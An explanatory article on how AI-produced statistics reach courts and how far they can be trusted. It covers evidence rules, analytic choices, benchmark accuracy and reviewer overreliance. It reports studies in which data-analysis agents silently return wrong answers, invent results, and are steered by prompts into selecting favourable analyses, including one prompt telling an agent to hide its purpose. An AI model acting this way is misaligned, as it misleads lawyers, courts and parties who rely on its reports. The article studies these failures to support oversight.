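# Human oversight of AI-generated statistical evidence in court

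## How machine-produced statistics reach a court

Statistical evidence uses numerical data to prove a disputed fact, for example that an employer paid women less than men or that a drug raised the risk of birth defects. Lawyers, expert witnesses and forensic laboratories now produce some of it with software that determines which records to count, how to group them or which formula to fit. An *automated analysis* is any statistical result that comes wholly or partly from such software. Human oversight is what people do to make sure a court can rely on the result. Courts mostly apply the older law of expert and documentary evidence, which differs between jurisdictions such as the US federal courts and the courts of England and Wales.

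In a simple example, a group of women sue their employer for unequal pay. Their lawyer obtains the payroll file, uploads it to an AI assistant and asks whether men earn more. The assistant returns a table of average salaries by sex, a bar chart, and a paragraph stating that women earn 12% less and that the difference is "statistically significant". The law firm Steptoe imagines a criminal case, a fraud trial in which the defence offers an AI-produced forensic accounting report to show that the government's theory does not fit the data.

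### Describing and inferring

The table and the chart are *descriptive outputs*. They summarise the file, as any count, average or percentage does, and make no formal inference beyond it. "Statistically significant" is an inferential claim. Inferential statistics uses data to draw conclusions about something outside them, such as a larger population or the process that generated the numbers, and it has to allow for chance. In court, the main tools for this are the p-value and the confidence interval. *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods* (Kaye and Stern, 2025), a chapter of the manual that US judges consult on scientific evidence, explains both through real disputes.

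The *p-value* is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as the actual data if a stated assumption, the null hypothesis, is true. In the late 1960s, Dr Benjamin Spock was tried in Massachusetts for conspiracy to violate the Military Service Act. The jury came from a panel of 350 people, of whom only 102 were women. Suppose the null hypothesis is that the panel was drawn at random from a population that was half female. The expected number of women is then 175, and the probability of a count at least 73 above or below that is about 4 in a quadrillion, so chance is not a believable explanation. If the panel had included 155 women, the p-value would have been around 0.04, just under the 5% threshold that analysts conventionally use to call a result significant.

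A p-value is calculated on the assumption that chance alone is at work, so a p-value of 0.04 does not mean that there is a 4% probability that chance explains the shortfall. Kaye and Stern cite a 2014 opinion in which a federal appeals court made this mistake, reading a p-value of 0.068 as a 6.8% chance that a correlation was due to chance. A small p-value also does not mean that a difference is large, because with enough payroll rows even a trivial gap in pay can be statistically significant.

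A *confidence interval* is a range around an estimate. When Richard Nixon sued for the value of his impounded presidential papers, appraisers valued a random sample of 500 boxes out of 20,000. In the simplified figures that Kaye and Stern use, the sample boxes averaged $2,000, which gives a total of $40 million. The standard error, the likely size of the error from random sampling, was about $100 a box, or $2 million on the total. Going two standard errors either way gives a 95% confidence interval of $36 million to $44 million. The 95% is the approximate share of intervals that would contain the true total if appraisers drew many samples and computed an interval from each, not the probability that this particular interval contains it.

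Both figures measure only random error. If the appraisers had overvalued every box, the interval would have been just as narrow but too high. Both figures also require a model of how chance entered the data. Nixon's appraisers drew boxes at random, but a payroll file usually covers the whole workforce, without sampling. A program will still compute a p-value from it, treating salaries as if they had been assigned at random, whether or not that comparison is reasonable. Kaye and Stern describe such calculations as reasoning by analogy and would have someone ask how good the analogy is.

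### The choices inside a table

The table can mislead a court, as can the inference drawn from it. To produce the table, some person or program had to make *analytic choices*, which are decisions that can change a result. The payroll analysis, for example, required deciding whether to include part-timers, people who left in March, and bonuses.

An "average" can be a mean or a median, and the choice can change the result. Suppose five women earn 30, 32, 34, 36 and 38 thousand a year, and five men earn 30, 32, 34, 36 and 88 thousand. The mean (add the salaries, divide by five) is 34 thousand for the women and 44 thousand for the men, a gap of 23%. The median, the salary in the middle, is 34 thousand for both, so there is no gap. Either set of figures could correctly be labelled "average pay". The median better describes a typical employee, while the mean is the right figure for questions about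 the total wage bill. In *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008), a dispute over $2.5 billion in punitive damages for an oil spill, the US Supreme Court considered a study of jury awards in which punitive damages were 0.62 times compensatory damages at the median and 2.90 times at the mean. The Court used the median and set a ratio of 1 to 1 as the upper limit for cases of that kind.

Merging categories can also make a statistic misleading. The maker of Triumph cigarettes advertised its brand as the winner of a national taste test. When tasters compared Triumph with Merit, 36% preferred Triumph, 40% preferred Merit and 24% found them about the same. The company added the 24% to the 36% and reported that 60% found Triumph as good as or better than Merit. By the same method, 64% found Merit as good as or better than Triumph. A federal court in New York rejected the company's claim in 1980.

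Choosing how to group the data is harder, because the right choice may depend on the legal claim. Kaye and Stern describe a hypothetical university that admits 44% of its male applicants and 33% of its female ones. The difference disappears when the figures are split by college, because engineering admits half of each sex, business admits a quarter of each, and most of the women applied to business. Similarly, a payroll can show a wide gap overall and none within any grade. Comparing pay within grades is relevant if the women claim that they earned less for the same job, but it hides the effect of the alleged exclusion if they claim that the employer kept them out of the better-paid grades. An assistant that has only the payroll file has no information about which claim they pleaded.

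### Three kinds of tool

A *chat assistant* is a general-purpose language model that people use through a conversation window and that can write and run code. The user uploads a file and asks a question in ordinary words. The model writes a short program, runs it and uses the result to answer. The arithmetic is usually right because the code does it. Problems arise earlier, when the model interprets a vague question. For example, "do men earn more" doesn't specify mean or median, so the model picks one. The user can often open the code, but no one is required to read it.

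An *agent* works toward a goal instead of answering a single question. If told to assess whether the employer underpaid women, it may open the payroll, delete duplicates, merge in personnel records, try several statistical models, change its approach after seeing the results, and deliver a finished report. The lawyer or expert may see only the instruction and the report, not the dozens of analytic choices made in between, including the analyses that the agent tried and dropped.

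*Purpose-built forensic programs* do one job, such as comparing DNA samples, toolmarks, fingerprints or voice recordings, by a method that the developer fixed in advance. Laboratory analysts who run them may understand little of their foundations. Kaye and Stern accept that once others have shown that a method works and where its limits lie, a practitioner may be qualified to operate it without being qualified to explain the research behind it. The problem is older than AI. In *State v. Garrison*, a 1978 Arizona murder case, a dentist put the probability of two sets of teeth being identical at about eight in one million, though he knew only that the formula was "computerized".

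### Three routes into the courtroom

The party that offers evidence is its *proponent*, and the party it is offered against is the *opponent*. Much depends on how the proponent introduces the analysis.

Machine-produced statistics can reach a court through an *expert witness*, who may give opinions because of special knowledge. If a labour economist analyses the payroll with an AI assistant and testifies to the conclusions, the tool is part of the economist's method. Furman (2026), the judge who chairs the committee that drafts the US federal rules of evidence, confirms in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that Rule 702, the rule on expert testimony, applies in that situation. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, a consultation paper from an advisory body in England and Wales, cites a 2025 survey in which 20% of 525 expert witnesses had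 used AI in that role. The respondents chose to take part and the figure covers every sort of use, so it is only a rough guide to how many experts use AI for statistics.

A *lay witness* may generally testify only about what they perceived. Federal Rule 701, reproduced in Crushendo's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2022), limits lay opinion to what is based on the witness's own perception and needs no specialised knowledge. An office manager who uploaded a file can therefore say which file went in and what came out, but not why the method was sound. Furman gives the example of facial recognition results presented by someone who merely "pressed the button". Rule 702 does not clearly cover such output. Proposed Rule 707, still a draft in May 2026, would fill that gap. Commenters on the draft disagreed about how often lay witnesses present such output. The New York City Bar Association and the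 American Civil Liberties Union said this already happens, especially in criminal cases, while a few others saw no problem yet.

A party can also offer the chart itself. The Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 1006. Summaries to Prove Content* (2024) allows a court to admit a summary, chart or calculation as evidence of records too voluminous to examine conveniently in court. The committee note to *Rule 1006* corrects courts that had told juries such summaries were not evidence. A table of payroll averages fits the rule well, but a sentence declaring the gap significant does not, because the records do not contain that conclusion. The proponent must let the other parties inspect or copy the originals, but that duty covers the payroll records, not the code or prompts used to make the chart.

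Whether a bar chart counts as evidence depends on how it is used at trial. If it only helps the jury follow other evidence, it falls under Federal Rule of Evidence 107, *Illustrative Aids* (2024). It is then not evidence, and it stays out of the jury room unless all parties consent or the court finds good cause.

### What the law asks of the expert

The U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023) allows a qualified expert to testify if the proponent shows it is more likely than not that the expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury understand the evidence or decide a fact, that the testimony is based on sufficient facts or data, that it comes from reliable principles and methods, and that the opinion reliably applies them to the case. Good software satisfies only part of this test. Testimony based on a regression lacks sufficient data if half the bonuses are missing from the file, even if the program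 is excellent.

The amendment of December 2023 spelled out the proponent's burden because many courts had left juries to decide whether an expert had enough data and had applied the method properly. The committee note in the U.S. Code calls those rulings incorrect. The amendment also stressed that each opinion must stay within what the method can support. Because reliability is a lower standard than correctness, the proponent does not have to prove that the expert is right, and a court can properly admit an analysis that is wrong.

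In England and Wales, *Part 35 Experts and Assessors* (2014) restricts expert evidence in civil cases to what the proceedings reasonably require. Rule 35.3, as ACCA's *Ministry of Justice civil procedure rules Part 35* (2023) sets it out, requires experts to help the court on matters within their expertise, and this duty overrides any obligation to those who instruct or pay them. Under the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 35*, the report should be the expert's independent product, and the expert must confirm that the opinions in it are "my true and complete professional opinions". An expert who makes a false statement without honestly believing it can face proceedings for contempt of court. An economist who lets an assistant draft the findings signs the same statement. The Civil Justice Council has proposed adding a declaration of AI use to it.

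### Who does what

The expert chooses the method, runs or supervises it, and defends it under questioning. Kaye and Stern suggest asking how the expert chose the final approach, whether there were alternatives, and what they showed.

The instructing lawyer finds the expert, supplies the data and the question, and decides what to serve on the other side. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Guidance for the instruction of experts in civil claims* (2014) expects both experts and those who instruct them to know the Part 35 rules. The lawyer can influence the result considerably. A US panel on statistical evidence, quoted by Kaye and Stern, thought it improper for a lawyer to try a series of experts and conceal the earlier ones from the expert finally retained. A lawyer can achieve the same end more easily by rewording a prompt until a helpful figure appears.

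The opposing party inspects the data, commissions a rival analysis, objects and cross-examines. In England a party may also put written questions to the other side's expert within 28 days of service of the report, and the answers become part of the report. American federal courts rely heavily on the opposing party, since the 2023 amendment does not require a judge to find the evidence reliable when nobody objects. A flawed table can be admitted because the other side lacked the time or skill to notice the flaw.

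In a US federal jury trial, the judge decides whether the jury may hear the evidence, and the jury decides how much weight to give it. According to the 2023 committee note, jurors may lack the knowledge to recognize when an expert's conclusion goes beyond what its basis supports. Most English civil trials have no jury, so the judge decides both questions.

### Checking, questioning and answering for the result

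In *Ayinde*, a 2025 English judgment that the Civil Justice Council quotes, Dame Victoria Sharp said that AI must be used "with an appropriate degree of oversight". "Oversight" here covers three separate tasks, and a person can do any one of them without doing the others.

Checking means comparing the output with something independent of it, such as the source data or a separately written program. A trainee could pick twenty employees from the payroll table and trace each salary back to a payslip. That would catch a column that the assistant had misread, but it would not show whether the mean or the median was the better choice, because both can be calculated correctly from the same salaries.

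Questioning tests the choices made in the analysis. In a pay case, for example, a questioner might ask why employees were grouped by grade, or whether the gap remains when part-timers are excluded. Asking such questions takes knowledge of the subject and of the legal claim. The opposing party has the strongest motive to ask them but often knows the least about what the software did.

Answering for the result means that a named person vouches for it and bears the consequences if it is wrong. Under the judicial guidance that the Civil Justice Council reproduces, English lawyers are responsible for whatever they put before the court. If the material is false, the court's powers range from public admonition and costs orders to referral to a regulator or contempt proceedings. A lawyer who files the pay chart is responsible for it even if nobody has traced any of the salaries or asked why part-time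 workers were included.

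## How an automated analysis can be wrong and still look right

A program that cannot find a file or a column usually stops with an error message, and someone fixes the problem. The errors that matter more in litigation, which computer scientists call *silent errors*, let the program finish and produce an ordinary-looking table. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined 580 test runs in which a data-analysis agent scored zero. In 405 of them, the agent delivered a normal-looking wrong answer and reported no failure, although it was designed to check its own work repeatedly. The agent ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is weaker than the leading models, so the rate is weak evidence about the best tools, though they are more likely to share the kinds of error.

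### From the data file to the written finding

When the lawyer in the pay case uploads the payroll, the assistant first has to work out what the entries mean. A column headed "salary" may contain annual pay for office staff and monthly pay for warehouse staff. The entry 03/04/2024 means 3 April in London and March 4 in New York. A blank cell may mean zero or unknown. *Data Analysis in the Wild* (2026), which tested the older model Gemini 2.5 Flash on real-world tables, lists date formats among the common causes of wrong answers. In other cases the model picked the wrong table or misapplied the data dictionary, the document that explains what the codes in a file mean.

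Warning the assistant about bad entries may not help much. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) compared marking the faulty cells in tables with repairing them. Across three systems, accuracy was 39 to 59 percentage points higher with the repaired tables, while marking alone brought small and uncertain gains. A lawyer who tells the assistant that "some of the start dates are unreliable" has therefore probably not prevented the errors those dates can cause.

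Next the assistant selects records and combines them. Salaries may be in one file and bonuses in another, and the program matches the two by employee number, which is called a join. A common type, the inner join, keeps only the people who appear in both files. Every employee without a bonus then disappears from the analysis, and if the employer rarely gave bonuses to women, the missing rows would have shown that. A join can also duplicate people, so that an employee with two entries in the personnel file is counted twice. In one run that Yan and colleagues examined, an inner join lost a whole year of data without any warning. In another, the agent was asked to put two top-five rankings side by side, but it paired every entry in the first with every entry in the second and returned a tidy table of 25 rows instead of five.

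*LongDS-Bench* (2026) lists similar but smaller errors, where the agent understood the task but wrote the wrong code. It joined on the wrong key, grouped by the wrong column, removed duplicates in the wrong order, or filtered with the wrong boundary. If the company defines full-time work as 30 hours or more and the code keeps only people who work more than 30, it wrongly excludes everyone who works exactly 30 hours.

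Some selection errors would get past a careful human. In *Argo-Bench*, Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues (2026) simulated a New York food-delivery company with 81 million orders, so they knew the true answer to every question they asked. One task was to compare how discount offers performed among members and non-members. A member whose card was declined kept the benefits for seven days and then lost them, but the contract stayed on the books for weeks. In 24 of the failing runs, the model determined membership from the contract dates, and seven of those runs had every other figure right to within a few dollars. In the only three runs that produced the correct table, the model rebuilt each customer's status from the billing history and compared it with the orders on which a benefit had been applied. Payroll data has similar ambiguities, such as whether someone on unpaid leave counts as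 employed.

A percentage also needs the right denominator. Suppose a firm of 200 women and 800 men pays bonuses to 60 women and 140 men. Women received 30% of the bonuses, which looks like discrimination when compared with their share of the population (half) and like favouritism when compared with their share of the staff (20%). The proportion of women who received a bonus is also 30%, against 17.5% of men. All of these figures are arithmetically correct, but a caption with only "women: 30%" could mean either women's share of the bonuses or the proportion of women who received one.

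Language models often go wrong at this point because the file does not include an explanation of its contents. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, Necula (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5 to write programs answering 30 questions from the databases of Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. A careless query there can return a figure for the total population instead of the labour force. Given only the question and the dataset's name, the model used the wrong filters in 39 of 90 attempts. When Necula added a card explaining the dataset's codes and units, that number fell to four.

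Sometimes the file does not record the quantity that the analysis is meant to measure. One *Argo-Bench* task was to find how many location reports the couriers' app had sent each month. The app sent a report every half hour for idle couriers, but the database kept only the hourly ones, and 46 of the 47 completed runs got all twelve months wrong. GPT-6 Astra identified the gap and wrote that its count did not establish how many reports the app had sent, but submitted the count anyway. If a lawyer copies the count into a witness statement without that note, readers of the statement will not see the warning.

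Errors in choosing a statistical test are harder to see, because the data table may have no errors. Suppose the payroll has twelve monthly rows for each employee. Men earn an average of $500 a year more than women, with a standard error of $500, which gives a p-value of about 0.32. A program that treats each row as a separate person has twelve times as many observations, so the standard error shrinks by a factor of the square root of twelve, to about $144, and the p-value drops to about 0.0005. The result now appears highly significant, even though the employees and the pay gap are the same.

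Forecasts have a related problem, which matters for claims about lost future profits. Tomitsuka and colleagues asked models for ranges that should contain the true value 80% of the time. Across 4,553 forecast series, the ranges contained the true value 44.8% of the time.

Miscalculation is less common than giving an answer in the wrong unit or form. Under Necula's two best conditions, six of 180 attempts failed because the values were wrong, while 13 had the wrong unit and 15 the wrong form of answer. Units are easy to confuse in a pay case. A gap that narrows from 12% to 9% has fallen by three percentage points, or by 25%, and the two sides will probably prefer different descriptions.

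The last step is writing up the results, where the text can go beyond what the table supports. It might call a difference significant when nobody ran a test, attribute a difference to sex when the analysis shows only a difference between the sexes, or turn "no significant difference" into "no difference". The last error tends to help defendants. A firm with 24 employees could pay women much less than men without the gap reaching significance, because the sample is too small to distinguish a real gap from chance.

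In *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026), Balani and Panda tested only the writing step. They gave a model fixed summaries of statistical results and asked what the results showed. A second model compared each answer with the correct interpretation. When the request was neutral, only one of 120 answers got the substance wrong, so a model given correct figures and a neutral question usually describes them properly. In pilot runs for *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), however, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu found confident reports whose results the agent had made up, and others in which it repeated the published findings of a famous study instead of analysing the data.

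### How accurate current models are

In September 2026, Tomitsuka and colleagues tested 14 models on 210 tasks set in a simulated company. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, solved 34.8% of the tasks, and GPT-6 Astra solved 27.6%. A task counted as solved if the model scored at least 95 points out of 100. Scores varied widely by type of task, with Opus 5.5 averaging 90 points on finance tasks and 35 on forecasts. Because the company was simulated and each model had one attempt per task, the figures are more useful for ranking the models than for predicting results on a real employer's records. Real records might well be harder. The consultants who reviewed the simulation said it differed most from their clients' systems in that its tables never contradicted one another.

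*SleuthBench* (Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models that could write and run code would find patterns planted in public datasets. The models correctly answered 83.8% of questions about faulty data, such as which label really meant "missing", and 41.9% of questions about how one variable affects an outcome. Scores on the harder second kind ranged from 18.8% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 71.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether sex affects pay once grade is taken into account is a question of that kind.

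Accuracy also depended on how the question was worded. Jia and colleagues asked each question twice, once in statistical terms and once as a manager might put it. On the harder questions, accuracy was 51.0% with the statistical wording and 32.8% with the business wording, which does not name the analysis to run. Lawyers are more likely to use the business wording. Giving the models ready-made summaries and fitted effects raised overall accuracy on the harder questions to 68.0%.

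Agents score much higher when someone has already decided what to compute. Vaughan (2026), in *SocSci-Repro-Bench*, reports a study by Alizadeh and colleagues in which two coding agents tried to reproduce published results from 54 social science papers. Claude Code succeeded on 93.4% of 221 tasks and Codex on 62.1%. Claude Code got every task right on 78.0% of the papers, and Codex on 35.8%. An expert report is more like a whole paper than a single task, because one wrong table can be enough to discredit it.

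Necula's results fall between these extremes and show how much the instructions matter. The share of attempts that were exactly right rose from 27.8%, with only the question and the dataset's name, to 76.7%, with the explanatory card and up to three tries. Even then, about one in five of the programs that ran gave a wrong answer. An earlier version of the experiment had scored one condition 23.4 points lower, largely because the instructions didn't say how to label rankings and units, so the scoring program rejected correct answers. Some of the measured error therefore came from the tester's vague instructions, and a lawyer's vague request can presumably cause similar problems in practice.

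These tests used different models and scoring rules, so their results should not be averaged. Together they suggest that a current model is fairly reliable at computing a clearly defined figure from a documented file, but much less reliable at deciding which figure answers a loosely worded question. A court cannot tell from either rate whether a particular chart is right.

Rerunning an analysis catches some mistakes. In one of Necula's conditions, the system sent the same request again whenever a program failed, and 10 of 15 such cases ended in an exactly correct answer. But those programs had failed visibly. *Confident and Wrong* (2026), a study of agents that repair software, examined silent failures and found that a model tended to write nearly the same wrong repair on every run. Switching models did not always help, because about half of the tasks that GPT-5 or Llama 4 got silently wrong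 were ones that both got wrong. Five matching pay tables could therefore all result from the same misreading.

### Defensible choices that favour one side

A competent analyst would correct any of the errors above once someone pointed it out. Other differences between analyses would remain even after the analysts discussed them. An economist who reports the median and one who reports the mean can both give good reasons, although one choice may help the women and the other the employer.

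Human analysts disagree like this even without a client. In a 2018 study on which Bertran and colleagues based their own, 29 teams used the same data on football referees to test whether dark-skinned players were more likely to get red cards. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they were, and nine did not.

Bertran and colleagues repeated the exercise with AI agents in place of the teams. They used the referee data, a randomised trial of whether AI assistance made programmers slower, and American election surveys. They used the surveys to test whether people who watch more television news hold policy positions that fit their ideology more closely. For each dataset, they fixed the hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate. The agent decided everything else, including how to clean the data, which other variables to adjust for and which statistical model to fit. The agents ran on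 four models from 2025, two from Anthropic and two from Alibaba's Qwen family, under five different sets of instructions. Another AI system then audited the full record of each run and rejected runs with serious faults, such as invented results or an estimate of the wrong quantity. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 passed.

On the television question, the estimates that passed the audit ranged from negative to positive, so acceptable analyses of the same dataset gave effects in opposite directions. The researchers traced the spread to ordinary choices: how many variables to adjust for, which regression method to use, how to calculate standard errors, and whether to pool surveys from different elections.

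*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) maps such choices in more detail for the question of whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state, which has long divided social scientists. The paper covers 4,392 analyses of the same survey data, all of which had passed an AI review of their methods. The estimated effect was negative in 71% of the analyses and positive or zero in the rest. The measure of immigration mattered most, and two reasonable measures pushed the estimates in opposite directions. Counting the immigrants already living in a country cut the odds of a positive estimate by about nine-tenths, whereas counting new arrivals multiplied them by about five.

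A confidence interval takes the choice of analysis as given, so it leaves out the uncertainty that comes from that choice. For the immigration question, the middle 95% of acceptable estimates spanned a range about 2.8 times as wide as the average 95% confidence interval of a single analysis. Miao and colleagues propose a companion to the p-value, the *m-value*, which is roughly the proportion of acceptable analyses that would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. One human team's result was highly statistically significant but had an m-value of 0.03, which means that only about 3% of acceptable analyses would give a result at least as extreme. An opposing expert could fairly challenge the m-value because it depends on which agents and instructions generate the comparison analyses, but it does address the choice of analysis, which the p-value leaves out.

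A few such choices create the same problem with the payroll. Five two-way choices give 32 possible analyses: mean or median, part-timers included or not, bonuses included or not, leavers included or not, and grades separate or combined. An agent can run all 32 in a morning and report only one. If there were no real gap and the 32 results were independent, the chance that at least one would be significant at the 5% level would be about 81%. Analyses of one payroll overlap heavily, so the true chance is lower, but it is still well above 5%.

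### Prompts that state the wanted answer

A party usually knows which result it wants, and so does the expert it pays. Bertran and colleagues tested what happens when an AI agent's instructions also indicate a preferred result. They used five sets of instructions. One was neutral, one described the hypothesis as probably false, one described it as true, and two told the agent to look for support for it. The milder of these two asked for an exhaustive search, within conventional practice, for the analysis most favourable to the hypothesis. The stronger made this the overriding goal and told the agent to keep the purpose out of its report.

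The share of runs reporting support for the hypothesis was higher under the most insistent instructions than under the sceptical ones, by 34 percentage points in the election data and 66 in the programming trial. The auditor rejected 57% of runs under the most insistent instructions and 23% under the neutral ones, which narrowed the gap between the conclusions but did not close it. Merely calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made a modest difference.

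That last finding would reassure an expert who accidentally reveals which side is paying, but Miao and colleagues got a less reassuring result. They gave AI agents a short paragraph stating a prior belief, for instance that immigration weakens support for welfare, or that it does not. They told every agent to "analyze it rigorously using your best statistical judgment" and did not ask for a particular result. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and worked on four questions, about immigration, coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds and then chose one to report.

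On all four questions, agents told to hold opposing beliefs reported different results, with each group leaning toward its assigned belief. On immigration, the gap between the two groups was 72% of the gap between human researchers with opposing views who had analysed the same data. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures so that they had no real connection with attitudes to welfare, the two groups still reported opposite results, though the gap was smaller.

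The full logs show that the two groups of agents had nearly identical results in the first round. They diverged as each agent used its earlier results to decide what to try next, and diverged further when it chose which model to report. For example, two agents with opposing views both found a small negative association in a simple regression. The anti-immigration agent treated it as evidence, while the other attributed it to differences between countries and added adjustments. Such adjustments are defensible, but the agent had more reason to add them because the result conflicted with its view.

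The two studies may disagree about mild prompts because their agents did different amounts of searching. Miao and colleagues required every agent to run 100 models, and the effect was almost absent in the first ten. Bertran and colleagues set no such quota. Fixing the target quantity in advance does not explain the disagreement, since Miao and colleagues found similar gaps when they fixed it. If the search explanation is right, a hint about the wanted answer does little harm in a single quick question but more in a long session of repeated requests to try another analysis.

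Reviewers had trouble detecting any of this from the finished analyses. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 reported analyses. Miao and colleagues also gave 40 of them to people with doctoral training in statistics or related fields, who saw summaries about as detailed as a published paper. A majority of these reviewers passed 31 of the 40. They often disagreed with one another, so the pass rate is rough, but it was no lower for one camp than for the other. Each run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68.

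Telling a model which answer is wanted can also distort its written interpretation while the numbers stay the same. Balani and Panda told the model to be brutally critical of a result that was real, large and consistent. In 29 of 30 answers it cast unjustified doubt on the finding, for example by criticizing the sample size. An opponent's expert who asks an assistant to demolish the pay analysis can expect criticism even if the analysis is sound. When told to search for any sign of significance in a study too small to settle anything, the model usually did not claim an effect, but in all 30 answers it described the result as a credible finding of no effect, which the data could not support. When the summary showed that another factor explained the result, no instruction changed the model's conclusion. The experiment relied on an AI judge, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

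*Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a similar pattern in another experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues. A prompt that invited confirmation raised the share of verdicts supporting the hypothesis from 10% to 90%. The prompt changed which results the agent reported, but not its statistical analysis.

In a 2026 experiment summarised by Balani and Panda, Asher and colleagues found that two coding agents refused direct demands for significant results and called them scientific misconduct. But the agents searched systematically for favourable models when the prompt described the search as a way of reporting uncertainty. A lawyer could write that second kind of prompt in good faith, since it is normal to ask a damages expert for "the upper end of the reasonable range".

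An expert who tells the tool which answer the client needs may therefore receive an analysis with no identifiable mistake, selected from many that reached different conclusions. Having never seen the alternatives, the expert may sincerely believe the result. In England and Wales, this is hard to reconcile with the expert's duty to give the court an independent opinion. In any jurisdiction, it leaves the cross-examiner little to challenge, because the report describes only the selected analysis. The evidence of selection is in the prompts and the discarded runs. Bertran and colleagues argue that analysts should disclose their exact prompts, just as they disclose code and data.

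Their study also suggests that settling the method before anyone sees the results leaves less room for selection. They gave AI agents the written method of one human team from the referee study and let the agents depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's original figure, so in that case the choices the team had left unstated had little effect on the result.

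### Labelling documents and counting the labels

So far the software has analysed existing data, but in some cases it also produces the data. Suppose the women in the pay case also allege a hostile workplace, and the employer discloses 20,000 emails. To save people from reading them all, an AI model labels each one "hostile" or "not hostile", and an expert compares the rates for emails sent to men and to women.

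A model can label almost every email correctly and still give the wrong answer about whether men or women receive more hostile ones. A model might be given 10,000 emails to men and 10,000 to women, with 1,000 hostile emails in each group. Suppose it wrongly flags 200 harmless emails in each group, and catches 900 of the hostile emails to men but only 700 of those to women, perhaps because the latter rely more on innuendo. It would have labelled 96% of the emails correctly. Its count would be 1,100 hostile emails to men and 900 to women, a difference far beyond what chance would produce, even though the true numbers are equal. Using more emails would make matters worse, because the p-value would shrink while the bias stayed the same size.

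*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often labels produced by language models lead to wrong conclusions. The researchers took 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as deciding whether a sentence in a British party manifesto leans left or right economically. Eighteen models produced 13 million labels, which the researchers used to test 2,361 hypotheses of the form "group A has more of this label than group B". They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one reached with human labels.

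Three kinds of wrong conclusion counted as errors: finding a difference that was not there, missing a real one, and finding a significant difference in the wrong direction. The combined error rate, which gives equal weight to cases with and without a true difference, was about 31% for the largest models and 50% for the smallest. Even when the models' labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated size of the difference was often far from the true size. The tested models belong to the GPT-4o generation, so these rates are too old to cite against a labelling exercise run in late 2026. The arithmetic of the email example still applies, because it does not depend on the model's age.

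Errors were most common when the p-value was near 0.05, where error rates approached 70%. Better models made somewhat fewer errors. Prompt style accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in risk, so the researchers found no wording that reliably prevented errors. By choosing which results to report from the 18 models and a handful of paraphrased prompts, a person could produce a false difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where none existed and hide a real one in 98.1% of the cases where it did. For 68.3% of the real differences, some combination of model and prompt reversed the direction. Baumann and colleagues add that this manipulation is nearly impossible to detect afterwards.

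Software can also replace survey respondents. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, reran a published study of AI-simulated respondents under 66 alternative set-ups. The correlation between patterns in the simulated answers and in real people's answers ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. A party that offered such a survey as evidence, say on whether shoppers confuse two brands, would be relying on a set-up whose correlation might fall anywhere in that range.

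One cheap check on machine-labelled documents is to have people label a sample. In tests by Baumann and colleagues, using 100 human labels alone kept false differences to around 10%, while mixing human and machine labels without statistical correction produced 30% to 40%. However, a sample of 100 will miss many real differences. The available corrections had a similar drawback, lowering the rate of false findings but raising the rate of missed ones by as much as 60 percentage points. Which mistake is worse depends on who has to prove what. The women alleging hostility lose if the analysis misses a real pattern, and the employer loses if it finds one that is not there.

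## Why people accept automated outputs they should question

A wrong pay table reaches a judge only after the lawyer who asked for it, the expert who adopted it, and usually the opponent have read and accepted it. Psychologists and engineers have studied this kind of acceptance for decades, first in cockpits and hospitals and now with language models. Very few have studied it with statistics prepared for a court, so most of the evidence available to lawyers comes from other kinds of work.

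### Measuring overreliance

*Overreliance* means accepting a machine's output when it is wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat it as a behaviour, distinct from the attitude of trust. A lawyer who distrusts an AI assistant may still paste its table into a report to save time. The usual measure of overreliance is the proportion of wrong outputs that a person accepts. *Underreliance* is the opposite mistake, measured by the proportion of correct outputs that a person rejects.

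Suppose a paralegal reviews 40 figures, of which 10 are wrong. The paralegal accepts six of the 10 wrong figures, which is 60% overreliance, and rejects three of the 30 right ones, which is 10% underreliance. A colleague who accepts everything has 100% overreliance and no underreliance. Counting only correct decisions would make the two look almost the same, at 31 and 30 out of 40, although the paralegal caught four errors and the colleague caught none.

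The simple ratio does not show what people would have decided without the machine. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a 2026 review of 22 experiments, describes two stricter measures that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. Participants answer a question alone, see the machine's advice, and answer again. *Relative self-reliance* is how often people who were right at first keep their answer after seeing wrong advice. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people who were wrong at first switch to the right answer after seeing correct advice. These measures isolate the machine's influence, but they require a first answer, and a lawyer who asks an assistant for the pay gap has usually not calculated it beforehand. The simple ratio may matter more to a court anyway, because a wrong figure does the same damage whether or not the reader would have made the same mistake alone.

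### Errors that survive review

The expected number of errors left in a report after someone has reviewed it is

N × e × (1 − d)

where N is the number of figures, e is the machine's error rate and d is the share of errors that the reviewer catches. If a report has 200 figures and the machine gets 3% of them wrong, it contains six errors on average. A reviewer who catches half of them leaves three in the report.

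*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), a mathematical analysis of how to pay people who check AI output, uses the same relationship for a single output. In the example, accuracy after review is 98.5%. But an opponent may need only one wrong figure to embarrass the expert, and if the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 200 figures is still wrong is about 95%. A reviewer who catches nine errors in ten lowers that chance to about 45%.

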